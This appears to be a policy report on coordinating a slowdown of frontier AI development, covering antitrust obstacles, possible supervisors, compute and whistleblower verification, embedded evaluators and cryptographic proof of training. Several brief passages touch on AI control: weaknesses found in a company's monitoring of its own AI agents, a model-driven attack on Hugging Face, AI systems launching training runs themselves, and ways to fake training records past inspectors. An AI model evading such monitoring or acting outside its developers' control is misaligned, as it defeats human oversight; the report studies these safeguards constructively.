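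Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient to AI developers than to the engineers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with the developers. The difference is real but only one of degree, since a badly built bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists, thinks the engineers' case arguably rules out weighing safety against lost competition.

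### How credibility becomes evidence

In coordinated pausing, several companies stop related work when one model fails a safety test. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause, and Felstead compares three versions.

The legally safest approach is for each company to decide for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company that stops alone faces little antitrust risk. A public offer to stop if others do is less clearly safe. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with analysts to signal to his only competitor how they might end a price war. A safety pledge is very different from a price signal, but a cautious lawyer would still want to read Anthropic's conditional statements before the company published them.

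In the intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, although one company's failed test would still stop another's work. A court may still find a common agreement behind separate contracts. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among e-book publishers, each of which had its own contract with Apple.

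A formal agreement among the developers carries the most risk, because a court could treat it as a plain restriction of output and condemn it per se. Rivals would also have the most reason to trust this kind of agreement. Felstead's central point is that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

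Antitrust law is a serious problem for assurance contracts. The signatures would be evidence of an agreement, as would a deposit that a company loses if it resumes training. A high threshold protects signers from pausing while their rivals carry on, but it also means nearly the whole market has agreed to hold back. If the contract were illegal, a court would probably refuse to enforce the loss of a deposit.

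Antitrust law could also break up a safety pact by giving a dissatisfied member a way to hurt the others. To break up criminal cartels, the Justice Department offers immunity from prosecution to the first member that confesses. If prosecutors treated a pause as such a cartel, a company that wanted to leave could report the agreement and let its former partners face the charges.

### Who would supervise a lawful pause

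The mildest remedy is guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC, which both enforce antitrust law. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They were working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In November the specialists in the Chamber's later survey were still asking for guidance, and almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption.

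The Justice Department was also considering an update to a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement covers technical warnings but does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development. A company can also request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, said in September that any leading AI company could have a meeting but none had asked for one.

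Antitrust guidance would not create a central authority, because it would give the agencies no power to order a pause. But it would bind only the agencies that issued it, so state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. A later administration could also withdraw it. Guidance may be enough protection for sharing test results, but it offers little to a company about to give up months of revenue.

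Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry, offers stronger protection. It lets the president or a delegated official invite companies to make a voluntary agreement when conditions threaten national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials monitor the meetings, and companies that follow the agreement gain a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies for the Covid-19 pandemic.

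A pause would be an unusual use of a law that normally helps industry produce more. The government would decide whether there could be an agreement at all, but it would not have the full powers of a central authority because companies could refuse to join. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, so his administration seems unlikely to invite an agreement.

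Congress could instead pass a narrow exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Semafor reported in September that senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). As described, the Banks–Schiff proposal covers only information sharing, so it would not make a pause legal.

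An exemption broad enough to allow a pause would require someone to check that companies used it only for safety. Congress set up a similar check for ocean shipping lines, which can coordinate without breaking antitrust law if they file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission. The commission can ask a court to block an agreement that harms competition too much. A similar body for AI could stop companies from coordinating but not force them to, so giving it this power would be fairly safe.

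Felstead thinks a legal mandate would be the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a specified threshold, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. The statute would also bind a company that refused to sign any agreement. But whoever enforced it would be a central authority within the United States.

The government's power would depend on how the law was drafted. In September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof of precautions and send in government auditors, while letting companies challenge a blocked release in court, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could try to halt a model, and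 only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

Those limits would make the power hard to abuse but nearly useless for pacing, because the case for pacing is that developers should slow down before a danger is near. In November Amodei proposed a wider power to block training or use when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). That could slow a race, but whoever set the thresholds and judged the safeguards would have considerable control over the industry.

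The US government can already compel AI companies without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, would prefer a new expert agency with a clear mandate from Congress. A written mandate could make the government's existing power more predictable as well as extend it, but it would not bind a Chinese developer.

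### The position in Europe

A US exemption would not protect the companies under EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In a discussion of pricing algorithms, Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes that a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough, even without a formal agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

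Article 101 allows agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if they restrict competition no more than necessary and do not eliminate it. A short pause tied to safety work might meet some of these conditions, but a pause by every leading developer would have difficulty meeting the last one.

Private damages claims can be far larger than a fine. After the European Commission fined several ethylene buyers €260 million for coordinating their price negotiations, sellers reportedly claimed more than €10 billion in damages, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*.

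### Pacts that shut out competitors

Antitrust officials have good reason to be wary of companies that ask to coordinate for the public's benefit. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the companies wanted barriers to keep out challengers. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

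Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Companies can already discuss many safety problems lawfully, so the two positions are closer than they look. A waiver for conversations would not settle the harder question of whether companies may agree to slow down. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

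Whether a pact shuts out smaller companies depends on whom it binds. If only the leaders pause, smaller developers get time to catch up, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. If everyone must meet the leaders' standards, the cost falls hardest on the smallest companies. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year takes 2% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but half at one with $20 million. Open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download, also can't recall a model or control how others modify it, so a rule that required either would in effect ban open-weight release.

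David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has called Anthropic's draft bill regulatory capture. He first attacked the bill in October, and did so again on 30 November after Amodei called for legislation. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, but Sacks associates the leading models with 10^27, about a hundred times as much (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He argued that a start-up adapting an open-weight model of that size would presumably face the full set of rules, and that "the regulatory capture could not be more obvious", as quoted in OhmyNews' *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?*.

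The charge looks weaker given the rest of Anthropic's plan. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind the bill covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Few start-ups come close to either threshold. When details of the bill leaked in October, Anthropic said the bill represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies", but its statement did not address the thresholds. If the final text left them out, Sacks would have a strong point.

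There is also a case for a low threshold. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could match today's 10^27 FLOP models with 10^25 FLOP in a little over four years, so a threshold set at today's frontier would soon miss equally capable models. But a low threshold will also cover more ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, so their protection has to come mostly from the financial test.

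According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on a system of approvals. Liability needs no agreement between rivals and no body to license models, and it treats harm the same way whether a small company or a large one causes it. But it works poorly for the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets.

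Leading companies could also capture the people who are meant to check them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expects embedded evaluators either to depend on the industry for high salaries or to end up applying for jobs at the companies they assess. He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. His objection to letting the industry police itself is therefore also an argument for a public authority that can force companies to comply.

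Antitrust law also limits what a voluntary pact can do about companies that stay out. The Montreal Protocol's members encouraged other countries to join by restricting trade with those that hadn't. If AI developers agreed to deny chips, cloud services or data to a company that refused to pause, they would be organising a boycott of a competitor, which carries a serious antitrust risk. Governments can lawfully apply that kind of pressure, but companies acting without them have to make the pact attractive enough for others to join.

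## Mutual verification between rivals

Even if a pause is lawful and enough developers sign it, each still has a reason to cheat, so the others must be able to detect cheating in time. Mutual verification means rivals check each other's compliance, directly or through inspectors both sides accept. They would have to check where the advanced chips are, what their owners use them for, and what research is under way. A limit on large training runs mainly requires checking the chips and their use, but a limit on AI systems that build their own successors also requires checking the research.

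*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks: to confirm that declared computing is what its owner claims, and to confirm that there is no undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. It describes six layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

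In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully, and together the layers could catch violations that one of them missed. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a violation in time, the chance that at least one did would be 87.5%. But Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of problems. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner, so a pause in the next year or two would depend mostly on those layers.

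### Where the chips are

Counting chips is the least intrusive method, and it is practical because a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. AI Frontiers proposes that these companies hand over records of what they have made and sold. Inspectors would compare the records with the chips that known projects declare, then investigate any gap.

Even a small gap between the chips on record and the chips in declared data centres matters. Suppose records show three million chips in a country and its declared data centres hold 2.9 million. The count is 97% complete, but the missing 100,000 chips are as many as xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. Some may be broken or in storage, and inspectors would have to find out which.

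A count of the chips inside a country would also miss those its developers rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented foreign chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and about a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk used an earlier model and put the overall share at more than a third, so outside estimates are still rough. A pact between the United States and China would therefore need customer records from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The US government took a step towards this on 16 November, when it issued a rule requiring licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. But the rule is one-sided, because it gives China no comparable information about American computing.

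Electricity records and satellite images can show inspectors where to look. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws around 140 megawatts (about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking), which is more than 100,000 American homes use on average, so it is hard to hide. But a satellite image or a power meter can't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

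### What the chips are doing

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish how they divide their computing between making models more capable and everything else. For every job, each company would log the chip time, who ran it and, for research, the code and data. It would convert the chip time to a common unit, because chips differ in speed. AI systems and human reviewers would then classify each job as capabilities work or not.

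Every two weeks the company would publish the resulting shares with an estimate of the error. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, so that outsiders could judge whether it had classified them correctly. A project's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the computing it used. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

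In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its computing for capabilities research. That includes 2% spent serving customers in exchanges later used for training. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. Pacing would cost a company much less than switching chips off, because it could sell the computing it took out of research.

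Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to understate their capabilities work. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If this means six percentage points of all computing, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%, which is still far below 66%. The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed design, and it depends on a definition of capabilities research, which they admit is hard to draw up. They include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

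A limit on the share also restrains a company less as its total computing grows. If the total grows to 3.3 times its current size, 20% of the new total is as much as 66% of the old one. To keep the limit equally strict, the agreement would have to lower the share as the company added chips, or limit the total too.

Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where lying has consequences. They would begin with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and move to financial disclosures or stricter regulation. A company's board might then check the numbers carefully to protect itself. This is a good way to bind American companies to each other, but it gives them little assurance about a Chinese company that doesn't answer to American courts.

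AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also recommends requirements on how US companies allocate computing, to be replaced by an international version as early as possible. It describes a rule based on each company's level of risk as ideal if the government implemented it well. But judgements of risk are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could abuse such a rule more easily. A rule based on shares of chip time is cruder but leaves officials less discretion.

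### How many visits are enough

Inspectors can also visit data centres and compare what they find with the declarations. Suppose an agreement covers 100 declared sites, two of which are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 20 sites at random each quarter. The chance that they miss both is (80 × 79)/(100 × 99), or 64%, so they have a 36% chance of finding at least one. Over two quarters, with a fresh draw each time, that chance rises to 59%. To reach 90% within six months, they need about 44 visits a quarter.

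Twenty visits may still be enough to deter a cheat. In the running example of the repeated game, with δ = 0.9, a constant 11% chance of discovery each month makes cheating unattractive. Twenty visits spread evenly over the quarter give about 14% a month, and 17 would be just enough. But this calculation assumes the others can still respond after a late discovery. If six months of secret work would give the cheat a decisive lead, twenty visits a quarter are far too few, because they leave a 41% chance of missing the work for that long. Even 44 visits leave a chance of about 10%.

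The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a violation whenever they visit the right site. If they recognise it only 70% of the time, 44 visits a quarter give a 77% chance of discovery within six months instead of 90%. Good leads help more than extra visits. If power records or a tip narrowed the search to 25 sites that included both offenders, inspectors who visited 20 of them in a single quarter would have a 97% chance of finding at least one offender.

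This calculation does not cover undeclared sites. If both offending data centres are missing from the list, inspectors could visit all 100 declared sites every quarter and find nothing. Besides random visits, inspectors therefore also need a reliable chip count and the right to visit unlisted sites when there is evidence of a hidden cluster.

### What employees know

People who work on a secret project know about it even if it is well hidden from satellites. An agreement could require each government to protect staff who report violations to inspectors and to let inspectors interview them. Suppose 200 people know of a violation, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. There is then an 87% chance that at least one of them reports it that year. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18%.

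Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple and have precedents, but Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear. Their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved, how loyal they are and how well they lie. People in an authoritarian state may also fear for their families, so their chances of reporting are neither equal nor independent. These methods could become less effective as AI takes over more research, because a secret project would need fewer people.

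National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. But a government may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its sources, so other parties can't easily tell whether its accusations are true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to an AI company. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any pacing commitment. Evaluators used to do most of their testing on finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development.

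Anthropic's version began in October with six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. They got company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's most extensive arrangement with Apollo's at OpenAI.

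| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed claims about specific models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
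| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they limit its conclusions |

The companies choose their evaluators. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers, and only METR is in the top tier, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI often approves individual team members as well, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

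Payment is a smaller problem with METR than it would be with a hired auditor. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be economically independent of it, and METR has traditionally refused payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says it looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could reduce the risk that evaluators will try to please a future employer.

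No law requires either company to keep its evaluators, so each can decline to renew an agreement. Amodei wants Congress to make embedded evaluators mandatory, which would remove that freedom. For now, a company that sends its evaluators away risks little more than its reputation.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, as an ordinary employee could. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee not on the approved list (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

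The criticism is fair, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses one useful concession, Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. A rival can learn something from the refusal even if it never sees the evidence.

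Access has already produced information that outsiders could not have obtained. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents during a three-week exercise. In November METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A rival that wanted to know whether Anthropic was pacing would find this estimate more useful than any public statement.

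The November study shows a difficulty that the embedded evaluators will also face, although it was separate from their work. METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what caused the speedup would show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He has a point, since helping rivals go faster would defeat the purpose of pacing.

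METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is close to being an inspector that both rivals accept. But the two companies gave it access separately and on different terms, and there is no common limit for it to check. To verify a joint slowdown, METR would need similar access to both companies and permission to tell each whether the other was complying.

### Inspecting a whole laboratory

Whole-lab inspection is the most intrusive method. Under a plan AI Frontiers published in August, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read code, internal messages, work logs and records of computing use, but could not change anything. According to AI Frontiers, companies already keep much of this information, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes.

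With this access, inspectors could check compliance with rules that counting chips can't verify, such as a limit on how long AI agents work without supervision or a ban on AI systems that start training runs by themselves. The proposal needs no new technology, a considerable advantage over chip-based monitoring.

The volume of material is a practical problem. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might direct a company's own AI agents to search its records, but the inspectors would then also have to trust the company's AI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers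 employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says he expects Anthropic's six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

Whole-lab inspection would also expose trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that inspections would change little because states can already steal these secrets by bribing staff or breaking into networks. This is too optimistic, because an inspector could read nearly all of the secrets, while spying only sometimes works and yields only some of them. The leader would also give away more than it received, and if the agreement collapsed, both sides would resume the race with the leader's best methods. Cryptographic proofs that confirm compliance without revealing the underlying data might eventually solve this problem.

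### Three precedents without a world inspector

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It bans military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Each state with a vote in the treaty's meetings can send its own observers to any station at any time, and American observers visited Soviet stations within a few years. The treaty had no permanent secretariat until 2004, and the secretariat doesn't carry out inspections. The arrangement has lasted more than 60 years, but it was easy to accept, since neither superpower had important military secrets in Antarctica or much to gain there by cheating.

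In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which both valued. By mid-1991 they had eliminated 2,692. For the first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year of the other's declared sites, a quarter of the rate in the example above. Each also kept up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, where they checked what left without searching everything inside. Inspectors could check what leaves a chip factory in the same way.

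The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American officials believed had first flown in about 2008. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspections of declared sites might not have exposed the missile sooner, but the case shows how long a dispute can last when one side relies on intelligence it won't fully publish.

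The closest model for rival AI developers may be the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina each ran nuclear programmes that worried the other, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents began by visiting each other's sensitive facilities. In 1991 the two countries set up ABACC, under a commission with two members from each country. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities.

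Later in 1991 the two countries signed an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has inspected alongside ABACC since 1994. ABACC's record therefore shows that rivals can build their own inspectorate first, but not that they can do without an outside check permanently. It helped that both countries had recently returned to civilian rule and that neither was close to a bomb that would have given it a decisive advantage.

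### Catching cheats without empowering the inspectors

Verification would work fairly well against cheating that involves declared data centres and many employees, because several methods could expose it. It would work worst against a small, hidden project, especially one that needed few people. Inspecting known sites more often would not fix this, which is another reason to set the limit well short of a decisive lead.

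A party might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could count refusal as a violation. Inspectors then wouldn't need the power to force entry, since the other parties could respond to the refusal without knowing what the inspectors would have found. If inspectors wrongly suspected a violation on 1% of visits, 44 visits a quarter would produce nearly two false alarms a year. The INF Treaty had a joint commission where the two sides could discuss such questions, and an AI agreement would need something similar to stop a false alarm from restarting the race.

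Inspectors who can only look and report are far from a central authority, because they cannot order anyone to stop. They are a weak check on a company that can dismiss them on its own, but if the law imposes them, the company loses its power to refuse. Two rivals could avoid both problems by appointing an inspector jointly and replacing the inspector only if both agree. Either rival could still leave the agreement, but it would have to do so openly.

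The risk grows if one organisation inspects everyone, because it would know more about advanced AI than any company or government and could favour one party by leaking another's secrets. Separate teams that answer to different parties would limit this danger, as they did under the INF Treaty. Monitoring equipment that can also shut down chips is even more dangerous, so Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any shutdown.

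## Structured transparency: proving compliance without revealing secrets

An inspector who sees enough of a company's work to verify a pause may also see enough to copy it. Structured transparency lets an outsider learn one agreed fact and nothing else. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) traces the conflict between openness and secrecy to three problems. People who receive information can usually copy it and pass it on. Facts also come in bundles. A driver who proves her age with a licence also reveals her address, and she can't cut out the birth date because nobody would trust it on its own. A trusted third party can look at everything and report only the relevant fact, but it then knows more than anyone else, and someone has to oversee it.

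Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts.

| Part | What it guarantees | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | An evaluator tests a model without seeing its weights |
| Output privacy | The result doesn't give away the inputs | A rival learns that a training run stayed under a limit, but not how large it was |
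| Input verification | The information comes from the claimed source | The evaluator can confirm which version of the model it tested |
| Output verification | The computation ran as agreed | The company can't alter the test to get a better score |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement alone | A new question needs the consent of both the company and its rival |

Output privacy is easy to overlook. If a rival could choose any limit and ask whether a training run stayed under it, ten yes-or-no answers would narrow the range of possible values about a thousandfold. An agreement therefore has to specify which questions can be asked, as well as protect the data.

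### What each technique proves

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the file or find a second file that matches. A company can publish the hash of its training records today and show the records later, and anyone can check that they haven't changed. Outsiders need to trust only the hash function for this check, but it doesn't show that the records were true when the company hashed them.

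A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a finished model. The company first commits to its weights, much as it would with a hash. An auditor then chooses the test questions, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The company runs the test and produces a short proof that the committed weights achieved the stated score. The auditor has to trust the mathematics but not the company's computers. However, the proof doesn't show that the company uses these weights in its products.

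Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from figures they keep secret from one another. Suppose three companies want to know the average share of their computing they use for capabilities research. Each splits its figure into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the pieces it holds and publishes the sum, and the three sums add up to the total. No single piece reveals anything, but any two companies could subtract their own figures from the total and learn the third's. The companies could prevent this by calculating only whether the average is below an agreed limit, but they would still have to trust one another to enter true figures.

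Trask and colleagues compare multi-party computation with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work directly on encrypted data. Multi-party computation needs less calculation but many more messages between the parties.

Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. A company and an inspector each send encrypted data, such as a model and a set of tests, to a chip with a protected area. Both have read the program that will run there. The chip decrypts the data inside the protected area, runs the program and releases only the result. In remote attestation, the chip also signs a statement of which program it ran, using a secret key that its maker built in. Everyone has to trust the chip and its maker. The UK AI Security Institute has tried the method in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

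Inspectors can also check a training record by repeating parts of the training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this method from research on proving who trained a model. The computers that repeat the work take in the record and output a verdict on whether it is genuine, and both sides have to trust them.

### A training run under a compute cap

Suppose two rival companies agree that no training run may use more than 10^25 FLOP. One of them trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the computation is six times the parameters times the tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company could use a version of Shavit's scheme to prove that it stayed under the cap without revealing its code, its data or even this figure.

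Before training, the company publishes a hash of its code, its settings and the order of its training data. It also has to start from random weights produced by an agreed generator. Otherwise it could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Publishing the hash in advance suits ordinary training on text better than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the company can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet.

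During training, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights. The chip's built-in software pauses the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and records a hash of that piece. The company also saves complete copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.

Afterwards, inspectors choose chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes. The company must match each hash to a point in a run it has declared. If it secretly continued the run past 10^25 FLOP, some chips will hold hashes that match nothing in its record. According to Shavit's formula, an owner of 100,000 H100s would have to submit about 1,500 of them a year to give inspectors a 90% chance of exposing such a run within 30 days of its end.

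The rivals then check that the record is genuine, using a small cluster of chips that both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, while the company controls everything that leaves the building. The company loads its code, data and checkpoints, and the cluster confirms that they match the published hashes. It then repeats randomly chosen segments of the training, from one checkpoint to the next, and compares the results. Because hardware introduces small random errors, the results only have to be close. Finally, a program adds up the computation and releases only a yes or no.

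If the record has 1,000 segments and the company fabricated 50 of them, repeating 60 segments gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one fabrication. This would take 6% of the original computation, or 1,000 H100s running for nearly two weeks at 40% of their top speed. If the company fabricated only five segments, the chance falls to 27%.

The weakest part of the scheme is its assumption that rerunning a fabricated segment on the cluster will expose it. Researchers have found ways to fake records that pass the original version of the test. A state might also use more computing power to produce a fake than it used for the real run. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work. Inspectors do have an advantage, because the company must commit to its record before it knows which tests they will use, and they can keep some tests secret.

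### Measured costs

A zero-knowledge proof of the whole training run would remove the need for a trusted cluster, but it currently takes far too much computation. *Kaizen*, a 2024 system that Liang and colleagues describe, can prove individual training steps for a small image-recognition network. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers language models, but only low-rank fine-tuning, which reduces computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) explains that training is harder to prove than running a model because the proof must also cover the calculations that update the weights.

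| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Kaizen* | One training step of an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of low-rank fine-tuning | 17–31 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The test score of a model with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The test score of a model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

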